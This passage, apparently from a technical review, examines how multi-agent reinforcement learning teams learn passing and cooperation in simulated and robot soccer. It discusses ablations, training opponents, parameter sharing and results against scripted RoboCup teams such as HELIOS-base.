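$$\text{OBSO}(x)=P(\text{ball goes to }x)\times P(\text{player controls it at }x)\times P(\text{goal from }x)$$

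The probability that the ball goes to $x$ comes from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to earlier movements of the ball between players. For the probability of control, the model assumes that the player keeps running in a straight line for a half-second reaction time and then heads for $x$ at a standard speed, while the ball travels there at the average speed of a pass. The last probability depends only on the distance to the goal. For each long pass received by a teammate, Liu and colleagues calculated the product of the three probabilities at the place where the teammate received the ball, using the situation at the moment of the kick. They then averaged the results over these passes.

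This number rose during the second phase, although the players were not rewarded for it and it was not computed as part of training. They were rewarded for scoring, for speed towards the ball when nearest to it, and for the ball's speed towards goal, and they lost reward for conceding. None of these rewards refers to the position of the player without the ball. A good position can increase that player's reward only through goals scored later, as in the previous section's account of learning to run into space. For this reason, Liu and colleagues treat the rise as a sign that competition produced the coordination.

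That reading may be right, but the rise could have other causes. Liu and colleagues refitted the model for every saved copy, including the running speeds and the chance of scoring from each distance. For example, a receiver with probabilities 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20 has an OBSO of 0.012. If the players learn to shoot better and the last probability becomes 0.30, the OBSO rises to 0.018 even if nobody's positioning improves. The reward for moving the ball towards goal also favours long forward kicks, and a player who receives the ball nearer the goal has a higher OBSO. The average includes only completed passes, so it leaves out a well-placed runner whose partner never passes.

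Fitting the model once and applying it to all the copies would remove the effect of better shooting. One could check positioning by comparing the score of each receiver's position with the average score of other places the receiver could have reached by the same moment.

### Passing networks

Researchers have also studied how passes are distributed over a team. In *How does AI play football?*, Scott, Fujii and Onishi (2021) analysed 15 saved copies from three training runs in Google Research Football. Each run was against the simulator's scripted team at a different level of difficulty. They also analysed five matches between three leading clubs of Japan's J1-League.

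The method treats players as points and passes as links. If player A passes to B ten times, the link from A to B has length 1/10, so frequent passes make short links. Suppose A also passes to C twice and B passes to C ten times. The direct link from A to C then has length 0.5, but the route through B is shorter, at 0.2. A player's betweenness is the number of shortest routes between other players that run through that player. Closeness is high when a player's shortest routes to everyone else are short. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, estimates how likely a player is to have the ball after a long series of passes.

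Scott and colleagues rated the copies by their results against each other. Higher-rated copies made fewer passes in total (correlation −0.5), though at p = 0.061 this could be chance. They completed a larger share of their passes (0.62), took more shots (0.77) and had higher average betweenness (0.72). Rating correlated most strongly with the lowest PageRank in the team (−0.91). That player is probably the goalkeeper, and better teams had learned to keep the ball away from it. The best copy was much closer than the worst to the Japanese clubs in average betweenness and in how much betweenness and closeness varied within the team, but not in other measures, such as average closeness.

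These results suggest that pass counts are a poor measure of learned football, since the stronger teams, if anything, passed less. However, the results are weak evidence of team play among decentralised players, because one controller ran the whole team by taking over one player at a time while built-in rules moved the others. The 15 copies were also snapshots of only three runs, so they are not 15 independent observations and the p-values are too low.

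It is also unclear what the network measures mean. Scott and colleagues interpret a large variation in betweenness as a balanced passing game that depends less on one player, but it could just as well mean that most passing routes go through a few players. They also cite earlier research on human football in which winning teams had lower betweenness, whereas their own better copies had higher betweenness.

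### Finding a fair baseline

A pass count reflects a team's style as much as its quality, so it doesn't directly measure cooperation. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) compares logged play from several fixed Google Research Football teams that had learned different ways of playing. A team called "defensive passer" averaged 116 completed passes per match against itself, and one called "flank pass" averaged 70. However, "flank pass" won the ball back more often (36 times compared with 26) and took slightly more shots (9.4 compared with 7.2).

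*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer* (2025) reports a passing accuracy of 92.3 per cent for its best method, in which each robot responds to the average behaviour of the others. A team that attempts only short, safe passes will also be very accurate, so to interpret this figure one would need to know how difficult the passes were, for instance how far they went and how close the nearest opponent was. Although the robots were identical, one of them consistently became the main attacker and took most of the shots. This may be because it usually started closest to the ball.

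In the predator-prey game described earlier, Atif and Atif and their co-workers compared each count for trained predators with the count for random predators facing the same trained prey. On the smaller grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method and physical limits. But they approached from opposite sides less often in 21 of the 24, and the pair gained from hunting together in only two. The count of joint catches alone would have suggested that they cooperated. Two predators that each run at the nearest prey would produce the same pattern, much as two football players who both chase the ball produce many short passes.

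They also found that a shared habit can look like teamwork. On the larger grid, some predators always chose the first action on their list, a step to the right, when several seemed equally good. The moves of two such predators were statistically more dependent on each other than those of predators that broke ties at random, but the two hunted no better together. The humanoid clones may well have shared such habits.

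Random players are too easy a comparison in soccer, because any team that can run would beat them on every statistic. One of the 13 opponents in the humanoid study acted at random, never touched the ball and so had no pass frequency.

A fairer comparison would use players that run and kick equally well but have never had a teammate, for example players trained one against one and then put on the same side. They should face the same opponents, since a weak defence makes any team's passes easier to complete. If 6 per cent of such a pair's touches were also passes, and its division of labour also reached 0.85, these figures would reflect individual skill. A simpler check for long kicks, using the existing records, is to rotate each kick by a random angle and count how often a teammate would still have been the nearest player to where the ball came down.

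## Controlled comparisons: which parts of the training produce team play

Training records show how passing and spreading out develop, but the players' skills, opponents and rewards all change at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In an ablation, researchers isolate one factor by retraining the system with one part removed or replaced and comparing the result with the original. If a team trained without strong opponents passed much less than an otherwise identical team, that would be good evidence that competition helps produce passing.

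Soccer ablations rarely show which parts of the training produce team play, because researchers usually compare agents trained with and without a given part by goals, wins or ratings. A part that raises the win rate may only help players stay on their feet or shoot straight. To find out whether it also affects cooperation, researchers would have to measure something like passing or spacing in both versions.

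### How MARLadona trains its players

MARLadona combines most of the parts that other systems use. Each player outputs five numbers, which set its walking velocity in two directions, its turning speed and a kick velocity in two directions. The kick works only when the ball is close enough. A game ends with a goal or after 30 seconds. Li and colleagues use six rewards:

| Reward | Scale | Who receives it | Duration |
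|---|---|---|---|
| Winning (+1) or losing (−1) | 100 | Whole team | Permanent |
| Ball leaves the field (−1) | 1 | Whole team | Permanent |
| Collision with anything but the ball (−1) | 1 | The player | Permanent |
| Speed of the ball towards the goal | 2 | Whole team | Until the first 75 per cent win rate |
| Speed towards the ball while no teammate has it | 0.5 | The player | Until the first 75 per cent win rate |
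| Facing the ball | 0.025 | The player | Until the first 75 per cent win rate |

None of these rewards is given for passing. But the collision penalty applies throughout training, so players have a reason to keep apart that is unrelated to receiving the ball.

MARLadona uses an encoder that ignores the order of the players. A simple network with one input slot for each teammate would have to learn the same thing separately for each slot, and it could not accept an extra player. For each nearby player, the encoder uses the same small network to convert that player's position and the observing player's own observations into 16 numbers. For each of the 16, it then keeps only the largest value among teammates and the largest among opponents. With two numbers instead of 16, teammates that produced (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1) would give (0.7, 0.9) in either order, and a third teammate would not make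 the result longer. The policy network combines this summary with the observing player's own observations. During training, the encoder covers at most the three nearest players.

The games get harder as the players improve. The program adjusts the size of the field and the goals based on the result of the previous game, so beginners have a better chance of scoring. At low levels, the ball also starts deep in the learners' own half, where they are likely to reach it first. The number of players grows with the team's performance, up to three a side.

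The opponents come from the store of past policies described earlier. Whenever the learners win an average of 75 per cent of their games against the stored policies, their current policy joins the store. The first time this happens, the three temporary rewards end permanently. Li and colleagues saw typical team play after about four hours of training and tested policies trained for about 21 hours.

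### Removing the shaping rewards

In their ablation, Li and colleagues removed only the temporary shaping rewards, and without them the players never learned to reach the ball. When the researchers instead kept these rewards throughout training, the players learned to play decently but won only 12 of 100 games against the default policy, drew 5 and lost 83.

This shows that the timing of the shaping rewards strongly affects playing strength, and it may also affect cooperation. A permanent reward for moving the ball towards goal favours a forward kick over a sideways pass, and a permanent reward for facing the ball discourages players from turning away and running upfield. But both could also make players worse at dribbling or finding a shooting angle. The simulator logs every pass, so Li and colleagues could easily have compared pass counts, but they report only results for the altered versions.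 They do say that most of the sophisticated cooperation appeared after the temporary rewards had ended, though by then the players had also trained for longer and faced better opponents.

Shaping rewards were less essential in the 2019 sphere game, where learners improved without them but started beating a randomly acting team much earlier with them. In the humanoid game, Liu and colleagues trained three populations with the drill priors (the tendencies learned in single-player practice) but with rewards only for scoring and conceding. These players learned to score, but they couldn't get up after a fall and moved slowly, perhaps to avoid falling. In all three systems, shaping rewards most clearly improved basic individual skills.

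### Adding rewards for cooperation

Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite change with the humanoids, adding one reward for kicking the ball towards a teammate and another for spreading out to control more of the pitch. This comparison is a more direct test of cooperation. If cooperation were failing to develop for lack of a reward, these rewards should have helped.

The resulting teams played well but were generally weaker than the standard ones. Most behaviour statistics barely changed, but the ball's average speed towards the opposing goal was about 30 per cent lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to design rewards that reliably encourage coordination, because a player has to balance them against its other rewards. They also suspect that a population of 16 was too small to tune the extra reward weights.

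This result is consistent with competition alone having already produced most of the cooperation that these players could learn. However, the search may also have given the new rewards too little weight to change much. Liu and colleagues trained three populations per training scheme but compared the behaviour of only the best player from each scheme, so differences between training seeds could also hide a modest effect on passing.

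### Individual skills learned beforehand

Other comparisons varied the skills players had before they had to play as a team. When Liu and colleagues removed the drill priors but kept the shaping rewards, the players in two of three populations never learned to run and rolled along the floor instead. In the third, they ran but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. Teams trained without the priors were much weaker than the standard ones, and their results varied more between seeds.

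Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, took the separation of skills further. They trained four-legged robots in simulation, mainly with two attackers against one defender, and later ran the policies on real robots. Separate policies first learn to walk, dribble and kick. Five times a second, a higher-level policy then chooses one of these skills, or stopping, and one of eight directions. For comparison, the researchers also trained an end-to-end policy that controls the joints directly 50 times a second. Over 1,000 games against a static opponent, the layered system won 98.3 per cent and the end-to-end system 37.5 per cent. The end-to-end robots controlled the ball erratically and often sent it out of bounds.

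If the opponent stood still, one robot could have won these games by dribbling past it, so the gap is mainly evidence about ball control. A second ablation has the same limitation. Su and colleagues gave the higher-level policy only walking, or only walking and dribbling, and trained each version with three seeds against defenders that acted at random or chased the ball. Adding dribbling helped, but without kicking the policy never learned to score in some runs. Players need to kick both to pass and to shoot, so this does not show which of the two made kicking useful.

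Su and colleagues originally included a fourth skill, "receive", with which a robot turned to face its teammate and stopped the ball. The higher-level policy sometimes chose it early in training but always abandoned it later. Receiving took extra time, because the robot had to turn round again to attack, whereas it could dribble or kick a moving ball straight on. Su and colleagues eventually removed the skill. The attackers still learned to pass, so they had found a different way of receiving the ball from the one designed for them.

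Su and colleagues say that no reward explicitly encourages coordination. This is true of passing, but the system does encourage the robots to spread out. Only the robot nearest the ball is rewarded for approaching it, and robots lose reward for being too close to one another. A hand-written rule also stops a robot from walking into another robot's predicted path. One attacker leaving the ball to the other is therefore weaker evidence of learned cooperation than a well-timed pass.

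### Evolution, memory and separate discounts

In their 2019 study of spherical players, Liu and colleagues added the training components one at a time, so the study gives the most detailed account of what made the players stronger. They measured each version's expected goal difference against three teams from earlier experiments. A match ends with the first goal, so a value of 0.2 could mean that a team wins 45 per cent of its matches and loses 25 per cent.

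Training began with independent learners that could not copy one another. Copying began after 2 billion steps, and performance across the population then rose quickly. Part of such a gain is automatic, since replacing a weak learner with a copy of a strong one raises the average even if no learner has improved. Copying also makes teammates more alike, which might make it easier for them to coordinate, but the study did not test this.

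Adding memory produced the next major gain. A player gets no information about who its teammates and opponents are, but a good position is worth more alongside a strong teammate. A critic with memory can infer how strong the other players are from their play so far in the match. With memory in both the critic and the policy, the team drew level with the three evaluation teams after about 22 billion steps, compared with 35 billion without memory.

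Against the evaluation teams, players with memory only in the critic seemed to do better than players with memory in both the policy and the critic, although memory in the policy could in principle help a player adjust to an unfamiliar teammate. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy with memory becomes too specialised to the habits of its own population.

Separate discounts for each reward sped up learning further. The team reached a goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, though it ended up slightly weaker against the evaluation teams than the version without separate discounts. But in a tournament among the newly trained teams, the version with separate discounts and memory in both networks had the highest rating, so which components make a team strongest depends on its opponents.

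Liu and colleagues did not compare passing across these versions. Separate discounts are a plausible cause of better cooperation, because they let a player give weight to goals far in the future and almost none to future rewards for running at the ball. But the results would look the same if the discounts only helped players learn when to shoot.

### Changing the opponents

If competition produces cooperation, then changing the opponents in training should change how a team plays. Su and colleagues used fictitious self-play, in which a team trains against a collection of past opponents. The attackers start against defenders that act at random or chase the ball. Their score is

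$$s = P(\text{win}) + 0.5\,P(\text{draw})$$

Once it passes a threshold, the program saves a copy of the attackers, freezes them and trains the defenders against all the attackers saved so far. Training then alternates between the two sides. The researchers describe increasingly elaborate attacks over these rounds. In one, an attacker waits with the ball until the defender approaches, while its teammate moves ahead to receive a pass and shoot. In a later attack, one attacker blocks the defender's path so that the other can pass forward from behind.

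These sequences fit the theory that passing becomes worthwhile against better defenders. However, Su and colleagues did not report results for attackers trained for as long against fixed defenders, so the passing could also have come from longer practice. Their attackers also learned to choose between passing and running alone depending on how the defender reacted, but a policy could learn this from a varied set of fixed defenders too.

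Smit (2022), in *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to eleven aside simulated robot soccer*, removed the special opponents. The games are full 11 against 11 matches in a fast two-dimensional simulator, where players see only what is in front of them. Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues, in *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to full 11 vs 11 simulated robotic football*, stress that the training needs only one graphics card and one processor. All players on a team share one policy with memory, and their critic sees the whole game.

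Ordinary self-play can fail without anyone noticing. If both sides play the latest policy and an update makes it worse, both get worse together and the win rate stays the same. A team may also learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. Smit therefore used a slowly changing opponent. After each update, its network weights move 1 per cent of the way towards the learners':

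$$\theta_{\text{opp}} \leftarrow 0.01\,\theta + 0.99\,\theta_{\text{opp}}$$

If the learners stopped changing, the opponent would close half the gap in about 69 updates. The program also freezes the opponent whenever the learners' average result against it falls below 0.55, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Making fewer, smaller policy updates on each batch of experience helps keep training stable.

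Smit also tested a league, in which the program saves a policy every ten iterations and chooses opponents with probability proportional to the square of their win rate against the current team. If three saved teams beat the current one in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of games, the learners face them about 78, 20 and 2 per cent of the time. Both methods worked, but with the league, results varied more between runs and the team learned slightly more slowly.

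When Smit replaced the slow opponent with the learners' latest policy, the team improved much more slowly against a scripted team of ball-chasers. The change also removed the freezing, so the experiment does not show how much each feature contributed. The result is weak evidence about cooperation, because each ball-chaser runs at the ball and kicks it towards goal, and a team could beat such opponents through better individual play.

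In another comparison, Smit's team never improved when ordinary layers replaced the attention in its networks. Attention computes a weighted combination of the information about the visible players and, like MARLadona's encoder, works for any number of them. The result supports using such encoders for large teams, though again only for learning to win.

### Training with 4 or 22 players

Smit also trained a team in games of two a side for the same 55 hours and then entered it in 11-a-side games. Here the thesis does measure something related to cooperation. Each row below shows a team's average over 500 games against the team trained with 22 players (the last row is that team against itself):

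| Team | Distance between teammates (m) | Distance to the ball (m) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 28.5 | 34.9 | 0.00 |
| Scripted ball-chasers | 8.4 | 16.6 | 0.20 |
| Scripted attackers and defenders | 30.7 | 30.8 | 0.29 |
| Trained with 4 players | 8.6 | 16.4 | 0.38 |
| Trained with 22 players | 26.9 | 31.9 | 0.52 |

The team trained with 22 players spread out far more than the one trained with four, and it won more often. Smit reads this as a sign that higher-level strategy develops only in the full game.

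The other rows make the spacing harder to interpret. Players that act at random are slightly further apart than the best team, because they barely leave their starting positions. The scripted attackers and defenders are even further apart, yet they do worse than the bunched team trained with four players. Spreading out therefore doesn't show that a team is strong or, on its own, that its players cooperate. Smit also notes that the players trained with 22 tended to slow down when far from the ball, which split them into an attacking and a defending group. A player could learn this habit without paying attention to its teammates.

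### Giving each player its own credit

A shared reward credits even players who did nothing useful. To estimate each player's contribution, Smit tried three algorithms whose critic also received the players' actions. One, a modified PPO, compared the critic's value for the action a player took with its value for the player's expected action. This resembles the difference rewards discussed earlier.

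All three algorithms beat the ball-chasers and then collapsed. One lasted about 40 hours of training, compared with about 100 for the modified PPO. Smit suspects that following the actions of 22 players was too difficult for the critic. Assigning credit to players more finely made learning less stable in this case, though it may still help smaller teams cooperate.

### Comparing whole learning methods

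In December 2025, Taourirte and Mia, whose best method had the 92.3 per cent passing accuracy mentioned earlier, compared four methods on simulated humanoid robots playing four a side. DQN learns a value for each action and picks the best one. PPO, as described earlier, adjusts the policy directly. The hierarchical method adds a planner that chooses a direction of movement for each robot at longer intervals. The mean-field method builds on this and lets each robot's value estimate depend on the average action of its teammates, so the calculation does not grow with the size of the team. The researchers ran at least 50 matches for each experiment and report these averages:

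| Method | Goals per match | Time in possession | Passes per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2.96 | 74.3% | 22.3 |
| PPO | 4.32 | 82.9% | 47.3 |
| Hierarchical | 5.26 | 88.2% | 52.2 |
| Mean-field | 5.93 | 89.1% | 60.7 |

Unlike most ablations, this comparison includes passing. Some of the increase in passes comes from longer possession. If each team had the ball for the whole match and kept passing at its own rate, the totals would be about 30, 57, 59 and 68. When in possession, PPO robots therefore passed almost twice as often as DQN robots. The planner made little difference to this rate, but it was associated with nearly one more goal per match.

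However, the researchers introduced the planner together with a reward meant to promote cooperation, so the extra goals could have come from either. This reward is larger when robots without the ball are closer to the opposing goal. A robot 1 metre from the goal adds 0.1 and one 4 metres away adds 0.025. The published reward formula also cannot be quite right. It adds up the reward terms, including 1 for a goal, and divides 1 by the negative logarithm of the sum. When a team scores, the sum exceeds 1 and the total reward becomes negative, so the program presumably used a different formula.

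These results do not transfer directly to decentralised players either. Each robot sends its observations to a central server, which chooses the actions for the whole team. The server can coordinate a pass by commanding one robot to kick and another to run, so neither robot has to predict what the other will do.

The gap between DQN and PPO may be more general. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) also found that methods based on learned action values performed poorly in its more complex games without special treatment.

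### Whether teammates should share a network

Most of these teams use parameter sharing, which could make it harder for the players to divide up roles. Suppose two teammates see the same thing and their attack succeeds only if exactly one of them goes for the ball. With a shared policy, each goes with the same probability $p$, so the attack succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. With separate networks, one player can learn always to go and the other always to stay, so the attack succeeds every time.

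In a real match, teammates rarely see the same thing, and when they do, an identifying number like the one Qin and colleagues provide can distinguish them. Separate networks should therefore help most when two players cannot see each other clearly and may both think they are nearer the ball.

Sharing one network among teammates has practical advantages. In a team of eleven, each separate network would learn from only an eleventh of the experience that a shared one receives. Smit also found that computing the whole team's actions in one batch was up to three times faster.

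Liu and colleagues trained separate learners in 2019 and clones in 2021. Long passes became more common in both studies, so neither arrangement seems to be necessary for passing. The studies cannot show which arrangement works better, because they also differ in the players' bodies, rewards and preparation. The 2019 learners were also not fully separate, because weaker ones received copies of stronger ones' networks.

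Smit and Su and colleagues used shared networks without testing separate ones. The Google Research Football benchmark uses shared networks for its full games because of results in smaller scenarios. A controlled test in the full game would have to train the same system with shared and with separate networks, then count passes and measure how players divide roles, as well as counting wins. It would also have to give each separate network as much experience as the shared one, which for eleven players means eleven times as many matches. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* reports that a single 11-a-side training run takes about 12 hours on a large server, so training separate networks could take five and a half days.

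## Matches against scripted opponents

Researchers usually measure a learned team's strength by its results against a scripted opponent, a team that follows fixed rules written by people. The MARLadona players won two thirds of their games against an opponent called HELIOS, while the players that Qin and colleagues trained in 2026 lost to HELIOS-base by more than twelve goals a game. Both results can be right because the two sets of matches shared little besides the opponent's name.

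### How a scripted team decides

In HELIOS-base, the player with the ball chooses its action by searching ahead, as Zare, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024) describe in *Engineering Features to Improve Pass Prediction in Soccer Simulation 2D Games*. The program lists the possible passes, dribbles and shots and predicts where the ball and the players would be after each one. It repeats this from each predicted situation to build a tree of action sequences. A function called the field evaluator scores every predicted situation by the position of the ball. The player then takes the first action in the sequence that leads to the highest-scoring situation.

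Suppose, with invented scores, that dribbling forwards leads to a position worth 40 and a sideways pass to a winger leads to one worth 30. If the winger could then play the ball through to a position worth 70, the search chooses the sideways pass. The program plans a move for two players but controls only one, so the plan works only if the winger's program also finds the through ball in its own search.

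Players without the ball mostly follow a formation, a hand-made plan that gives each of them a place on the pitch. More elaborate teams also decide during play who should take which place. *B-Human '26* explains how one current team does this with real humanoid robots. The robots vote on a tactic, which is a list of positions such as left midfielder, and each robot then works out which teammate should take which position. The rule makes the longest run as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. If one assignment requires runs of 5 and 5 metres and another requires runs of 1 and 8 metres, the robots choose 5 and 5, although the total distance is greater. Every robot uses the locations that the players last sent each other, so they should all reach the same answer.

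When a B-Human robot goes for the ball, it keeps its place in the tactic, so no teammate moves over to fill the gap. The team found that this spreads the players out and makes passing useful. The robot with the ball rates each pass by multiplying the estimated chance that it arrives by the estimated chance of scoring from there. A pass with chances of 0.8 and 0.3 is worth 0.24, so the robot chooses it over a direct shot with a 0.15 chance of scoring. The robots learned to walk, kick and stand up by reinforcement learning, but people wrote these tactical rules. B-Human won all its three-a-side and five-a-side matches in its division in 2026.

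A scripted opponent is a convenient benchmark because it stays the same, so matches against it reveal changes in strength that self-play can hide. If its code is public, other researchers can use it too. The same two teams still get different results from match to match because the RoboCup 2D server normally adds random noise to the players' actions.

### HELIOS-base and the HELIOS team

HELIOS is a Japanese team that has competed in RoboCup since 2000. Its developers give away software called HELIOS-base so that others can build teams. The software contains a code library, a sample team, a visual debugger and a formation editor (Akiyama and Nakashima, *HELIOS Base*, 2013). Researchers who report testing against HELIOS-base mean the sample team.

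The competition team does much more than the sample team, which does not prepare for its opponents. The *HELIOS2013 Team Description Paper* (Akiyama, Nakashima and Yamashita, 2013) describes combining tree search with a model of the opponent. *HELIOS2018*, on that year's champion team, covers ways to get better evaluation functions for the search and to adapt the strategy to the current opponent. *HELIOS2022* (Akiyama, Nakashima and Hatakeyama, 2022) reports that results differed significantly when teams played anonymously, as one would expect if teams prepare for particular opponents.

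*Fractals2019* (2019) reports that about 80 per cent of teams in the league had nevertheless adopted the free software as their starting point by 2016, and more than 90 per cent by 2019. *Cyrus2D base* (2022) names two champions that used it, Gliders in 2016 and Fractals in 2019. The Gliders developers improved their version partly through what they call human-based evolutionary computation, in which people propose changes to the code and keep the ones that work. They changed formations, passing and the use of stamina, among other things. Competition teams built this way presumably beat the unmodified sample team, but it is unclear by how much. Beating HELIOS-base therefore does not show that a learned team is as good as RoboCup champions.

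The champion teams are also still largely hand-written, judging by what their developers publish. HELIOS won its eighth title in 2025, beating the Chinese team YuShan 2–0 in the final. *TDP HELIOS2024* (Akiyama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2024) describes its main advance as a faster way to recognise the opponent's formation during a match. Smit wrote in 2022 that teams in the RoboCup simulation leagues relied on hand-written strategies and used reinforcement learning only for small components.

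Cyrus, the 2021 champion, has since added learning in this limited way. Sayareh, Zare and colleagues (2023), in *Observation Denoising in CYRUS Soccer Simulation 2D Team For RoboCup 2023*, use a network with memory to clean up the players' noisy observations. The Cyrus developers also trained networks to predict passes, using about 1.4 million passes from 3,000 matches that Zare and colleagues recorded of the HELIOS sample team against itself. The network that did best in such matches predicted the receiver correctly about 84 per cent of the time, but only about 63 per cent when the opponents were leading teams from RoboCup 2019. A scripted team's passing choices evidently depend on who is defending, although its rules do not change.

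### MARLadona: three opponents and three starting positions

Li and colleagues tested their players in three-a-side games against the learned team itself, a simple scripted bot, and HELIOS. In the scripted team, the player nearest the ball runs to it and kicks it straight at the goal, while others act as goalkeeper and defender.

For each opponent, they played games from three starting positions. In "offensive" games the ball started deep in the learners' own half, so that they would probably reach it first and could attack. In "defensive" games it started deep in the opponents' half, and in "equal" games it started in the centre. The players started at random places within their usual areas. A game without a goal in its 30 seconds counted as a draw. The results, averaged over the starting positions, were:

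| Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | about 80% | 16% | 4% |
| HELIOS | 66.8% | 4.2% | 29% |

When the learned team played itself, the results were roughly symmetrical. Whichever side had the ball in its own half at the start dominated and completed most of its passes. The starting position can therefore give one of two equal teams a large advantage, but averaging over the three positions largely cancels it out.

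The learners beat HELIOS from all three positions. They also passed more reliably, though both sides lost the ball often. The learners had not trained against HELIOS, so they cannot have won by learning tricks that work only against it, as a team that trains against a fixed opponent can.

It is less clear how strong this version of HELIOS was. Li and colleagues chose it because HELIOS had won six world championships, but the competition team won those titles, and the publication they cite describes the free software, HELIOS-base. To run it in Isaac Gym, the researchers wrote a server that exchanges messages in the RoboCup 2D format, and they re-created the movement and kicking of RoboCup 2D as closely as they could. A scripted team like HELIOS plans by predicting where the ball will roll and who will reach it first. Any difference between the copy and the original makes these predictions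 less accurate, whereas the learned players had trained in Isaac Gym from the start. HELIOS-base is also a sample team for games of eleven a side, but it played these matches with three players.

Li and colleagues call the learned players poor defenders, a weakness that a better opponent might have exploited. When the opponents had the ball far away, the players often drifted about aimlessly. In larger games, players often crowded together, sometimes so badly that play stopped. The win rate of 66.8 per cent applies only to three a side, because in the seven- and eleven-a-side games that Li and colleagues illustrate, the learned team played against a copy of itself.

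*TRAPS Extended Team Description for RoboCup 2026* (2026) describes a training environment that a team in the league for small wheeled robots built directly on MARLadona. The team warns that ball skills learned in simulation may not work on its physical robots.

### Eleven learners against HELIOS-base

Qin and colleagues' learners play HELIOS-base in its original simulator, RoboCup 2D, eleven against eleven, with the opponents running the complete decision program. Matches last 3,000 decisions, or five minutes of open play, and continue after a goal. Hand-written rules control both sides during free kicks and other restarts. The researchers also turned off the random noise in the players' actions and relaxed the limits on stamina.

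The researchers trained each method for 30 million steps with three training seeds, then played 50 matches per seed. IPPO and MAPPO differ only in whether the critic sees the whole game. QMIX estimates a value for each player's action and combines these into one value for the team. IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX choose from 19 actions, such as "through pass", which HELIOS code carries out. ParaDQN directly chooses a basic command, such as a kick, and its power and angle. For comparison, they also tested teams that pick at random among the actions allowed at each moment.

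| Team | Goal difference per match | Goals scored in 150 matches |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | −12.71 | 3 |
| MAPPO | −12.83 | 2 |
| Random choice from the menu | −19.47 | |
| QMIX | −22.78 | 0 |
| ParaDQN | −26.22 | 0 |
| Random basic commands | −31.18 | |
| HELIOS-base against itself | 0.04 | |

IPPO and MAPPO therefore did learn, but mostly to concede fewer goals. QMIX did worse than choosing at random from the same options. Results for IPPO and MAPPO varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 3.7 goals, so the gap of 0.12 between their averages is not meaningful. The small gap is consistent with the earlier finding that a centralised critic often makes little difference, but teams that play this badly are a poor test of that finding.

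HELIOS-base is a difficult opponent partly because it defends well. To check one of their rewards, Qin and colleagues ran 510 matches between two HELIOS-base teams. The two sides together scored 465 goals, fewer than one per match, and only about 2 per cent of possessions ended in a goal. HELIOS-base scored almost 13 goals a match against the IPPO players, whose defence must therefore have been very weak.

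The rewards explain some of this. The team received +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding, and a further reward based on a map of how valuable each part of the pitch is for the attacking side, which other researchers had derived from professional football. The team received this further reward only when one of the learners could kick the ball and the ball was in a more valuable place than at any earlier point in the match. The map's highest value is 0.57, so the reward could add at most that much in a whole match, while conceding 12 goals subtracted 12. It made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total size of the rewards that IPPO and MAPPO received in the final matches. A learner that hardly ever scores therefore gets little feedback except the penalty for conceding, which is the same for all eleven players.

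The way the researchers chose actions in the final matches may also have worsened the results. During training, the program draws each action at random from the player's probabilities, but in the final matches it always took the most probable one. Qin and colleagues noticed that IPPO and MAPPO players away from the ball gave similar probabilities to moving in several directions. If a player's probabilities are 26 per cent for moving up the pitch, 25 per cent for down, 25 per cent for left and 24 per cent for right, it wanders around its starting place in training, and the team roughly keeps its shape. In the final matches, it goes up the pitch every time, and the team loses its shape. The random team does not have this problem. Some of the −12.7 may therefore reflect the test procedure, though a team that kept its shape only by moving at random had not learned to hold a formation.

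### Attacks near the goal

The same learners did much better in short attacks near the goal. Qin and colleagues set up five scenarios in which the learners start with the ball and HELIOS-base controls any active defenders. An attack ends when the learners score, the ball goes out, the defenders win it, or time runs out after 20 to 30 seconds. "Empty Goal" has one attacker and no opponent, and "Blocked Shot" adds a defender. "Support Option", "Passing Lane" and "Compact Defense" have several attackers and require increasing cooperation. The table gives the share of attacks that ended in a goal, with both the value-map reward and a restriction on the menu of actions described below. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds.

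| Scenario | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX | QMIX, each seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Goal | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | |
| Blocked Shot | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.43 | 0.96, 0.86, 0.00 |
| Support Option | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.71 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.41 | 0.86, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Passing Lane | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.36 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.00 |
| Compact Defense | 0.32 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.56 |

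QMIX's results can depend heavily on the random seed. In Support Option, one run scored in 86 per cent of attacks and the other two never scored, giving an average of 29 per cent. A researcher who had trained only once could have concluded either that QMIX solves the task or that it cannot learn it. In the hardest scenario, all three runs scored in 42 to 56 per cent of attacks, better than IPPO and MAPPO. ParaDQN scored every time in Empty Goal but almost never with several attackers.

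The restriction on the menu, known as an action mask, removes actions that are impossible at that moment, such as passing without the ball. It also makes shooting the only available action whenever a player can shoot according to the HELIOS rules, so the learners do not have to work out when to shoot. With neither the mask nor the value-map reward, every method scored in at most 1 per cent of attacks in the three scenarios with several attackers.

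The mask does not always help, however. In Support Option, IPPO scored in 83 per cent of attacks with the value-map reward alone and 71 per cent with both the reward and the mask. In Compact Defense, it scored in 32 per cent of attacks with both, 8 per cent with only the mask and none with only the reward.

Qin and colleagues designed the later scenarios to require support from teammates, but they report how often the attackers scored, not how often they passed. An attacker who dribbled past everyone would do as well on this measure as two who worked together. Scoring rates fall from Support Option to Compact Defense, which may be because the attackers find it hard to cooperate, but the rates would also fall if the defence became harder to beat.

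### Smit's handcrafted teams

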